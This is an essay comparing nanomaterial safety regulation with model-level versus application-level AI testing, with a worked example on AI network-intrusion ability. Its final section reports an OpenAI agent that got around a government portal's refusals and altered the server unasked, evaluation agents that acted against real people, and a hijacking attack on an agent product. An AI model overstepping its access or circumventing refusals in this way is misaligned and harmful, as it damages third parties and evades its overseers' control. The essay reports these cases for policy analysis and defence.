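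How the money was spent matters more than its share of the budget. Kessler cites an estimate that animal testing of every nanomaterial then on the market could take more than 50 years and cost more than $1 billion. By 2021 the US government had spent more than that, but mostly on other things, including university centres that studied how particles behave in cells, soil and water, and work on measurement and predicting toxicity. These were sensible subjects for a young science. But German chemical companies and a Japanese team ran the four published inhalation studies of nanotubes that meet OECD standards, two each. At David Warheit's figure of about $2 million for a long-term inhalation study, 1% of the American money would have paid for six more.

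### Magic Nano and the Chinese print workers

In March 2006 people in Germany fell ill after using Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and ceramic surfaces. On 31 March, BfR's *Exercise caution when using "nano-sealing sprays" containing a propellant!* (2006) reported 39 cases of breathing trouble. Six patients had fluid in their lungs and needed hospital treatment. The notice described the sprays as containing nanoparticles. Some activist groups called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology (Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, 2009).

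In April BfR still did not know the cause, but its experts suspected the spray can. A propellant, unlike a pump, can produce droplets small enough to reach the deep lung. Older waterproofing sprays had caused similar illnesses. On 26 May BfR (2006) announced that the products contained no nanoscale particles, according to the manufacturers' information and tests it had commissioned. "Nano" referred to the very thin film that the spray left on the surface. By then the institute had received more than 110 reports.

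Public concern faded quickly once officials found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, although the victims' injuries were the same. Marchant and colleagues see this as evidence of a double standard against nanotechnology. The case also shows how long it can take to identify the cause of harm. The patients fell ill soon after using one brand in one country, and poison centres were collecting reports, but officials still took eight weeks to rule out nanoparticles, the cause suggested by the product's name. If the spray had contained nanoparticles but had a different name, officials might not have looked for them.

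A more serious case came from a print workshop in China. In 2009 Yuguo Song and colleagues, doctors in Beijing, described seven women aged 18 to 47 who had spent 5 to 13 months there spraying a polyacrylate paste onto plastic boards. All seven had fluid around their lungs, and two died. The doctors found particles about 30 nanometres across in the patients' lung cells and chest fluid, and nanoparticles in the workplace too. They suggested that long exposure to nanoparticles might have caused the damage.

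Other scientists were not convinced. Nobody had measured the air while the women were at work, and the workshop would have been dangerous even without nanoparticles. Its ventilation had broken down months earlier, the women had only gauze masks, and heating the paste gave off fumes that alone could have injured their lungs. The doctors' explanation may be right, but finding particles in a cell does not show that they caused the harm.

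The clearest individual case is much milder. In 2014 Shane Journeay and Rose Goldman described a 26-year-old chemist who began weighing out nickel nanoparticle powder on an open bench. She developed a blocked nose and a flushed face, and her skin started reacting to her earrings and belt buckle. A patch test confirmed a nickel allergy. Doctors could connect her symptoms to the powder because they came on quickly and nickel is a well-known allergen.

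### Does the absence of a disaster mean success?

In 2011 Kessler reported that nobody had definitively attributed a human illness or death to an engineered nanomaterial, and no harm on the scale of asbestos has come to light since. Sally Tinkle, an official at the NNI's coordination office, told Kessler that the lack of reported acute illness was "a little bit reassuring", but that the effects of long exposure still needed study.

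How reassuring it should be depends on the chance that someone would have noticed the harm. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a material causes serious harm, and *d* the probability that people would have detected such harm by now. If nobody has detected any, the probability of harm becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 20%. If detection was 95% likely, the lack of reported harm cuts the probability of harm to about 1%. If detection was only 10% likely, the probability falls only to about 18%.

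Illnesses that appear within days are fairly likely to be detected. German poison centres picked up Magic Nano from a few dozen cases, so a widely used sunscreen that made people ill within a week would probably have come to light. Slow diseases can be harder to detect. If dust exposure added a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of lung cancer, the level NIOSH used in setting its limits for titanium dioxide, 10,000 exposed workers would have 10 extra cases. Roughly 6% of Americans get lung cancer, so about 600 of these workers would have had it without the exposure, and chance alone could easily move that number by 24 in either direction. Ten extra cases of mesothelioma would stand out because the disease is so rare, but probably only after decades.

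Officials also lack much of the information they need to make the connection. Kessler describes companies dropping the word "nano" from packaging. Sutcliffe says they did so because they feared a public backlash, though European labels seem to have had no effect on cosmetics sales. Even France's register does not track the health of the people who handle the materials.

Several other explanations for the lack of reported harm are probably true of some materials. Low hazard is a good explanation for many, though not for straight nanotubes. Low exposure explains more, because manufacturers fix most nanotubes inside plastics or batteries, and healthy skin keeps out the particles in sunscreen. Precautions must have helped in factories that enclosed their equipment, but they were far from universal. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues describe a journalist's 2006 visit to a nanomaterial company, where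 workers in dusty face masks were emptying buckets of fresh powder.

Agnes Kane, a Brown University researcher who had found that nanotubes had asbestos-like effects in rodents, told Kessler she was fairly confident that there would be no epidemic of "nanodiseases" in 20 to 40 years. Maynard thought long-term damage to the environment was more likely than short-term harm to consumers, but called this informed speculation. Both views are plausible, and the evidence on products such as sunscreen has since become more reassuring.

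It is too early to tell for nanotubes. Estimates of early production are unreliable, with one putting it at 900 tonnes in 2003 and another at 65 tonnes in 2006. Output in 2022 was more than 14,400 tons, an increase of between 16-fold and 220-fold. Most people who have handled nanotubes in bulk therefore started recently. If any of them develop a cancer as slow as those asbestos causes, it will probably not appear before the 2040s.

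## The argument that AI should be tested by application

Governments must decide how much to test AI models themselves and how much to test the things people make with them, much the same choice they faced over nanomaterials. A model is a program trained on huge amounts of data. An application is a product or task that uses the model, such as a tool for sorting job applicants, and has its own users, instructions and safeguards. One model can power thousands of applications, and some companies and scholars want regulators to concentrate on the applications. Microsoft's version of this argument draws most directly on nanotechnology.

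### Microsoft's study of eight fields

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered outside experts from civil aviation, cybersecurity, finance, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals to compare how their fields test for risk. The experts then wrote a case study on each field. Microsoft summarised the lessons in June 2025 in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, and expanded on them in a podcast and an August white paper, which describes the experts as independent.

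Regulators of aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals require strict tests before a product can be used. These tests give strong assurance but are slow and expensive, and many were introduced after well-documented failures. Cybersecurity specialists and bank regulators work in conditions that keep changing, so they use tests more to learn about risks than to decide what to allow. Microsoft found genome editing and nanoscience useful comparisons for AI because both are general-purpose technologies whose risks vary widely depending on how they are used.

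Jennifer Dionne, a materials scientist at Stanford University, wrote the nanoscience study. She counts structures below 1,000 nanometres as nanoscale, ten times the usual limit, and her examples include drug carriers, catalysts, batteries, robot parts, self-healing building materials and computer chips. The case for testing by application is very strong for a category that broad, because no single test could usefully cover both a cancer drug and a chip. It is weaker for a narrow category such as straight carbon nanotubes.

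Amanda Craig Deckard, a public policy director at Microsoft, described Dionne's findings in the final episode of the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025). The study compares chemicals, consumer electronics, medicines and construction. According to Deckard, these fields differ greatly in how particles reach people and in how risky the use itself is.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in how AI is tested, because it sells AI products and has invested heavily in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Deckard said that good testing of applications would build trust and so "unlock more applications". The outside experts wrote the case studies, but Microsoft chose the fields and decided which lessons to apply to AI. Its commercial interest is mixed, though, because it sells so many applications that it would also bear much of the cost of testing them.

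### The argument, step by step

The argument has three steps:

1. The risk of a general-purpose technology depends on how people use it.
2. It is therefore hard to say in the abstract how much risk is too much, or to design a test for it.
3. Assessors should therefore concentrate on particular uses, where they know whom the technology could harm and how.

Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke about genome editing in an episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, distinguished hazard from risk. The hazard that an editing tool will change the wrong gene exists wherever the tool is used, but the risk is much greater if the edit makes a lifelong change to a patient than if it produces a familiar kind of crop. In the 1980s American officials considered regulating biotechnology as such but chose to regulate its products under existing laws. Daniel Kluttz, whose team reviews Microsoft's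 riskier AI projects, welcomed Charo's comments.

Microsoft's Deckard said that application testing in nanotechnology and genome editing works alongside testing of the technology itself, and that AI "certainly" needs both. She complained that companies know even less about how to test a finished AI system well than about how to test a model. So Microsoft is arguing about how much emphasis each kind of testing should get, and people who cite nanotechnology as a reason not to test models go further than it does.

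Titanium dioxide supports the first step of the argument. It is safe in a lotion on healthy skin, unwise in a fine spray and possibly dangerous as factory dust. If regulators had made a single ruling for all uses, they would have either banned a useful sunscreen or permitted dusty workplaces.

Carbon nanotubes are a reason not to take the argument for testing by application too far. Toxicologists had identified the danger of straight nanotubes before car batteries became a large market for them. The eventual use affected how many workers might breathe the dust, but not what a long, stiff fibre does in the lung. Although risk depends on use, regulators can learn a great deal about it before they know what the use will be.

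The claim about thresholds is about half right. The EU and Canadian cut-offs for what counts as a nanomaterial do not indicate how dangerous a powder is. But NIOSH recommended a limit for nanotubes in workplace air without knowing what the workers were making. Knowing the exact use also does not always make a threshold less arbitrary, as the court case over toddlers' exposure to silver-treated cloth showed.

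The third step does not follow from the other two. Assessing a use requires information about both hazard and exposure, and the hazard information usually has to come from tests on the material, as it did for nanosilver in cloth and titanium dioxide in sunscreen. If a standard test method gives false results on particles, as some of those the OECD examined did, every application review that relies on it can repeat the mistake.

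Cost is another reason to test the technology itself. Suppose a hazard study costs *H*, an assessment of exposure in one use costs *E*, and a material has *n* uses. If every use needs its own hazard study, the total is *n*(*H* + *E*). If all the assessors share one study, the total is *H* + *nE*, which saves

(*n* − 1) × *H*

David Warheit put the price of a long-term inhalation study at about $2 million, so sharing one study among ten uses, instead of repeating it for each, would save about $18 million. This works only if the hazard is the same in every use. A new coating can change a particle, and a developer can change a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so some tests would need repeating. But an employer, a hospital and a bank that all build on one model should not each have to discover that it makes up facts when users press it for an answer.

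### Regulating uses or regulating models

Perault (2025) makes a stronger claim than Microsoft. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. American law left the basic protocols of the internet alone and held websites and users responsible for what they did. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers but doesn't regulate how hammers are made. Fraud and discrimination are illegal with or without AI, so Perault would fund training for prosecutors. He also thinks rules on building models would favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. He works on policy for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

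Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI with people instead of hammers. Everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people only for crimes they commit. His *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) objects to testing what a model can do, because nobody can foresee every task, tool and setting its use will involve. A model may use a tool that did not exist when the testers approved it. Stoica wants independent monitoring of how AI behaves in use. He chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models by its users' votes, so he too has a stake in which kind of evaluation governments prefer.

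Stoica's argument also weakens the case for the application testing that Microsoft favours. He criticises the EU's AI law for requiring developers of high-risk systems to define an intended purpose in advance and show before sale that the system suits it. If nobody can predict how people will use a model, a test for one declared purpose will also miss much of what they do with it.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) takes a more moderate position. It recommends that rules target uses and their effects, and that they use technical measurements sparingly as proxies for risk. The 100-nanometre cut-off was a poor proxy of this kind. The paper also recommends that regulators consider the whole chain of events that leads to harm, including safeguards outside the AI system. HeiQ's dissolving packets were a small example of such a safeguard, because they protected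 textile workers without changing the silver.

Ritchie takes the opposing view in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He urges a British government under Andy Burnham to keep Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. He concedes that in 2024 the case for such rules relied heavily on abilities that models might one day have, but argues that models now have them.

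Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* also rejects the product approach, but argues that policy should focus on the companies that build models and on who controls data and computing power. In his view, product rules are for deciding whether one product's drawbacks are acceptable, while AI forces choices that cut across many areas at once. The nanotechnology record partly supports him. Drug reviewers weighed harm against benefit very well for a single medicine, but nobody was responsible for adding up a person's exposure to titanium dioxide from every source.

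"Regulate the use" therefore covers two different policies. Microsoft mainly means assessing an application in its own setting, often before release, while Perault mainly means punishing people who cause harm. The nanotechnology record supports punishment much less than assessment, because somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause before anyone can be punished. That was hard even with the Magic Nano spray, which made people ill at once, and it would be much harder with a cancer that develops slowly. Computer records may make some AI harms easier to trace, but a person who gets subtly bad advice from a model may never find out.

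Commercial interest has long been a problem in arguments like these. Environmental Defense Fund (2008) complained that promoters of nanotechnology told investors it was revolutionary but told regulators it was a small change from what came before. An AI investor who compares models to hammers is open to the same complaint.

### How an AI model differs from a nanoparticle

The main practical objection to testing AI by application is that AI has too many applications. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* accepts that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is harder to evaluate than earlier machine learning, partly because it has so many uses. In *Regulating AI*, an interview published by the American think tank AEI, the economist Bronwyn Howell contrasts generative AI with a new medicine, where the people at risk are obviously those who take it.

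Nanotechnology regulators had far too many materials to test, and focusing on a particular application narrowed the choice. The most powerful AI, by contrast, consists of a small number of models that a few companies make and other people put to a great many uses. In the cost calculation above, *n* is very large and there are few hazard studies to pay for, so testing the technology itself is more cost-effective for AI than it was for nanomaterials.

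Supporters of application testing can reply that most uses do not need a test. Since 2019 Microsoft has required its teams to ask whether the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or harm human rights. Only projects that might do any of these go to Kluttz's team. This is a sensible way to send a hiring tool for review but not a spelling checker, though it depends on what the project team can foresee.

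American chemicals law offers another way to deal with unknown uses. When the EPA has too little data on a new nanomaterial, it often restricts the material to the uses the company described in its notice, according to Mondaq's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on US Developments*. An AI developer could similarly restrict a model that it runs on its own computers, though it would have to recognise forbidden uses from what people typed. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the trained program work), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and ignore the restrictions.

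Users may also discover that a model can do things its developer never tested for. Medicines can have unexpected effects too. Health agencies found rare cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, for example, but the vaccines had not changed. A model can gain abilities after release because someone writes a better prompt, connects it to a new tool or sets several copies to work together. Testers can look for these abilities in advance by trying such methods, but they will not think of every method.

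Stoica's reply is to keep monitoring the model in use, and he is surely right about this. Deckard warned that in medicine, companies do not always carry out the studies required after approval, because the incentives and regulators' limited staff are concentrated on the approval decision. Software companies have done better in one respect, since many accept reports of security flaws from outside researchers and some pay for them. Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the findings. A drug regulator can change a label or withdraw a product, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

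A further objection is that a model can do harm before there is any application to test. Developers use new models in their own work, for example to write and run code, and a model could damage the company's systems or those of outsiders. Someone could also steal the model before its release. Tests that begin when a product goes on sale would come too late to address these risks.

The nanotechnology record strongly supports this objection. Tests on finished products would have missed the danger to workers who handled loose nanotube powder. One reply is to treat the developer's own work as an application. Charo noted that most American universities require researchers who use modern biotechnology to go first to a biosafety committee, which looks for dangers they have overlooked. AI companies could have similar committees, preferably with outside members. But such a committee would have to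 judge an experiment by what the model can do, so the technology itself would still have to be tested.

Nanoparticles also have no intentions, and hardly anyone sets out to hurt people with them. This affects the arithmetic of risk. If use *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and would cause harm *h*ᵢ, the expected harm is the sum over all uses:

*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

The probability of each use of a sunscreen or a sock depends on people's ordinary habits, so an assessor can reasonably ignore a bizarre use. But someone who wants to do damage looks for the use with the largest harm, *h*, and makes it happen. An assessor who studies only the uses that developers intend will then miss the use that matters most.

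Perault answers that the law should punish the offender. Punishment is enough for most crimes, including most crimes committed with AI. It works much less well when the damage could be enormous or the offender is out of reach. Governments already act before a crime in such cases, by controlling who may obtain explosives and dangerous germs. Stoica's comparison with people has a similar gap. He cites driving and medicine as models of good regulation, but drivers and doctors must pass tests before they start. He accepts testing before release as a baseline, so he is closer to his opponents than his title suggests.

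AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, complicate the matter further because there may be no human offender. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, which involved OpenAI. The company has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, and the scope of the EU's reporting duty is uncertain. A regulatory system that relies on learning from harm in use will not work well if the regulator may not hear about the harm.

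The last difference is how quickly AI systems change. A nanotube stays the same through years of toxicology testing, so the results are still useful at the end. Ritchie recalls that two years before he wrote, the best AI systems could barely search the web on their own. By the time a two-year study of a model was finished, most people would have stopped using that model.

The speed of AI development is a good reason not to copy the OECD, which took 11 years to publish its first guideline for nanomaterials. It is a weaker reason not to test models, because application tests go out of date just as fast. Suppose 1,000 companies build on one model and its developer replaces it twice a year. Testing each new version of the model would require 2 rounds of tests a year, while repeating every application review would require 2,000 reviews. Many of those reviews could be brief if the model tests found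 no important change. Each AI test also needs a date for its replacement. Shin and colleagues draw a similar lesson from radiation safety, where regulators improved their standards by revising them repeatedly as knowledge grew.

Application testing is still useful despite these differences, because a model test cannot show whether a hospital's staff will trust a wrong answer, or whether a hiring tool will reject good applicants in a particular town. But most of the differences make the case for testing the technology itself stronger for AI than it was for nanomaterials. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) divides the work accordingly. For most uses of AI, such as coding assistants and customer service, familiar tools like standards, audits and liability are enough. Extreme uses call for limits tied to what a model can do, independent audits and release in stages. The same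 model may serve both kinds of use, so somebody has to test it for extreme abilities even if nearly all its customers use it for everyday tasks like email.

### Maynard and Dudley's different lesson

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley had drawn another lesson from nanotechnology in October 2023. Their article in The Conversation, *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, is mostly about who should take part in decisions and says little about where to test AI. They credit nanotechnology's success to early work with many kinds of people, including non-experts such as activists and social scientists. This work produced partnerships, agreed standards and the OECD's programme. By contrast, they wrote, the White House was mainly consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

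Some of the nanotechnology cases support this argument. Wastewater utilities, which were not nanotechnology experts, objected to Samsung's silver washing machine before the EPA changed its mind about it, and an environmental group raised the possibility of babies chewing on adults' clothes. Groups like these are good at thinking of uses and exposures that a developer has missed, and application testing needs that skill.

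Officials did not always take the advice of the people they consulted. The EPA, for example, did not follow 2005 advice to prepare compulsory reporting rules alongside its voluntary programme. Many of the resulting measures were voluntary. In Chalmers University of Technology's *How should we govern nanotechnology*, the researcher Surber describes the growth of "soft" rules that lack traditional enforcement. Maynard himself helped to write the 2013 review, which found that governments had asked good questions early but been slow to act.

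He also helped lead the work that he and Dudley praise, as co-chair of a government group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects and later as an adviser at the Woodrow Wilson Center. That gives him first-hand knowledge and a reason to think well of the results. Wide consultation may have helped the public accept nanotechnology, but there are other explanations. Most products posed little danger to their users, and many people never knew they owned one. Consultation also did not prevent all hostility, since the article mentions public protests and a bombing campaign against researchers.

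AI would also be harder to open to outsiders in the same way. The US government had put about $40 billion into nanotechnology research by 2023, through more than thirty agencies, according to *NNI at 20 years*. It could make the field pay for social scientists and public meetings because it funded so much of the laboratory work. Private companies finance most of the development of the leading AI models, so a government that wants outsiders involved will probably have to require it.

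### What an analogy can establish

The choice of comparison can determine the conclusion in advance, as McCray found in the early debate on nanotechnology. Makrehchi shows the same for AI, where a comparison with nuclear technology leads to audits and export controls, while one with the Industrial Revolution leads to retraining and competition policy. Microsoft's eight fields would also have supported several conclusions. Someone who started from aircraft or medicines would have favoured strict tests before release.

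Microsoft singles out nanotechnology and genome editing because both, like AI, have many uses. The comparison is therefore most reliable on questions that depend on this variety, such as whether one safety limit can suit every use. It is a poor guide to deliberate misuse or to agents that act on their own, because nanomaterials do not pose those problems.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that such comparisons can be useful even between very different technologies. They can supply concepts, warn of policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Nanotechnology is useful for the first two. The distinction between hazard and exposure helps clarify what model tests and application tests can each find, and the British and American reporting schemes are a warning against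 expecting companies to volunteer safety data. Nanotechnology is less useful as a source of ambitious proposals, since most governments extended existing laws to cover it.

Hatz also notes that scholars see limits in this kind of reasoning, because history provides only one case and nobody can rerun it with a different policy. The evidence for nanotechnology is slightly better, because countries and laws treated similar particles differently. France made companies report and Britain did not, and the difference in what the two governments learned is hard to explain in any other way. But no major government tried a single nanotechnology law with compulsory testing of every material, so there is no evidence on whether that would have worked better than what they did. The results for health are also still incomplete.

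A single case can still disprove a general claim. Straight carbon nanotubes are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can assess a technology's danger until its uses are known, and the spray can and the tube of sunscreen are a counterexample to the claim that testing the technology is enough. Neither example can establish how well a particular test of an AI model works, which requires examining the test itself.

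## A worked example: testing an AI model's ability to break into networks

In 2026 the leading AI models gained the ability to break into well-protected computer networks without human help. This ability is a property of the model, much as stiffness is a property of a nanotube, but the harm the model can do depends on who runs it, what it can reach and whether anyone is monitoring it. Network intrusion is therefore a good case for comparing tests of a model with tests of a product.

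### Testing the model on its own

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures a model's ability to break into networks by having it attack simulated ones, called "cyber ranges". AISI started with public hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid.

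The early ranges were more realistic, but their designers planted weaknesses that led step by step to the target. One of them, The Last Ones, had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another government body, helped to review its defences. Nobody deliberately planted a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in. Their task was to take control of the research part of the network,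 and they were not told how.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

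Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, but the true rate could still be well below 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would win all 12 runs about once in 20 tries:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. AISI said the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). The budget of time and computing power is a little like the dose in an animal study, where finding no effect at one dose does not rule out an effect at a higher one.

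AISI ran the test under conditions that helped the models. It switched off the cyberattack safeguards that the public versions have. The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Because of a configuration error, the models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

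Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Zero Energy also lacked the old, hard-to-protect equipment that real networks often contain. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Help Net Security reported that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own.

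A test of one of the same models by Irregular, a security company, seems to conflict with AISI's result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on simulated network attacks but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and the extra access in AISI's range may explain some of the difference. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. That near-tie matters because AISI's range had no defenders to evade, so its result is weak evidence of how either Astra model would do against a good security team.

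OpenAI had set a threshold for this ability without reference to any product. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave both Astra models this rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating. So a developer can define a dangerous level of ability before knowing how customers will use the model, though testers still need to agree on what counts as a hardened target.

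### Removing hacking material from training

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed documents and practice tasks about cyberattacks from the model's training, but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change.

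The filtered model failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%, but it remained a capable hacker. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%. Without the filtering, the new one would have gained 57.5 points, and the filtering removed about a sixth of that gain:

9.5 / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17

The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

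Manufacturers of titanium dioxide do something similar when they coat the particles to make them less reactive in sunlight. Like the coating, the change in training is part of every copy of the product. This mattered especially for Kimi because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, block dangerous requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can then often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Restoring missing knowledge is probably harder, since someone has to find the material and train the model on it, but a determined group could try.

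Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. That limit will rise whenever a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking. AISI found that the best open models it tested in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Companies and hospitals therefore have little time to improve their defences before attackers can run such a model without the developer's safeguards.

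### Testing a product that uses the model

A shop might use a model as a customer-service agent that can look up orders and refund up to £50. Application testers would check whether a customer could talk it into refunding £500 or revealing someone else's address. They would try it with confused and dishonest customers, and see how quickly staff noticed a problem and switched the agent off.

The answers depend largely on how the shop sets up the agent. TechInformed describes NCSC guidance that an organisation should first decide who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The organisation should also give the agent no more access than it needs. A model that is very good at hacking is much less dangerous if it can reach only a list of orders, provided the restriction works.

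In July 2025, experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, they could take control of the computers it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would have missed the attack, because the danger came partly from the software around the model.

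Customers pay for a security tool because it can find weaknesses. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration errors in a trial version of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems as a result. A full test of a commercial tool would also count false alarms and check that the tool stayed out of systems it had no permission to examine.

Testers can measure safeguards too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once more often than not:

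1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices the first few can close the user's account. Protection therefore depends on monitoring as well as refusals. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk.

The shop's testers would have no reason to check whether their agent could take over a company's network. They would also test only their own copy, with their own permissions and safeguards, although another customer might give the same model far more access. Most shops wouldn't have the money or expertise to spend five months building a cyber range.

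### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had given the agent questions about public spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

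The Medicare site also refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the refusals. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor".

An ordinary application review might well have missed this danger, because looking up public statistics sounds harmless and checking only whether the answers were correct would have revealed nothing about hacking. Testers could have found the problem by blocking the agent's route to an answer and watching what it did next. But this agent was not part of a product on sale, so a review before sale would have come too late.

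A test like Zero Energy would have shown that an agent could break into an ageing website, but AISI tells its models to break in, whereas OpenAI's agent did so unasked. Developers therefore also need to test what a model tends to do when it meets an obstacle. This is another test of the technology, because the tendency can appear in any product that gives the model enough access. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since described requiring the model, before internal use, to pass an evaluation of whether it behaved as intended, and monitoring agents' complete runs.

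Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, and by 1 October it had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring evaluations in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. In 2004 the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised laboratories to handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. The same advice makes sense for an AI model whose behaviour nobody has yet tested.

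Monitoring after the event worked, but slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament. OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs and had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It told the Australian government 29 days later by emailing a public inbox for security tips, and staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it was sent.

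Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI could still reconstruct what its agent had done because it had kept records, whereas the doctors who treated the Chinese print workers had no measurements of the air the women had breathed.

### Four stages of testing and the time available

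The main stages of nanomaterial testing have close equivalents for a model that can break into networks.

| Stage | Nanomaterials | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Characterise the material | Measure size, shape, coating and purity | Record the exact version, safeguards, tools and budget |
| Validate the test | Have several laboratories test the same batch | Have several testers run the same model on the same range |
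| Assess the product | Estimate how much silver a child gets from cloth | Check what an agent can reach and who can stop it |
| Watch after sale | Collect reports of illness and side effects | Keep records of agents' actions and report incidents |

AISI did the first stage better than many of the OECD's sponsors had. It identified the models it tested and disclosed that their safeguards were off. Readers of the OECD dossiers often could not tell which material a laboratory had tested.

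Validation is the weakest stage so far. The configuration error in Zero Energy is the sort of artefact that toxicologists had to learn to look for, and AISI plans to correct it. Another organisation could check the result by running the same models on the corrected range. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000, roughly a thousandth of the price of a long-term inhalation study in toxicology.

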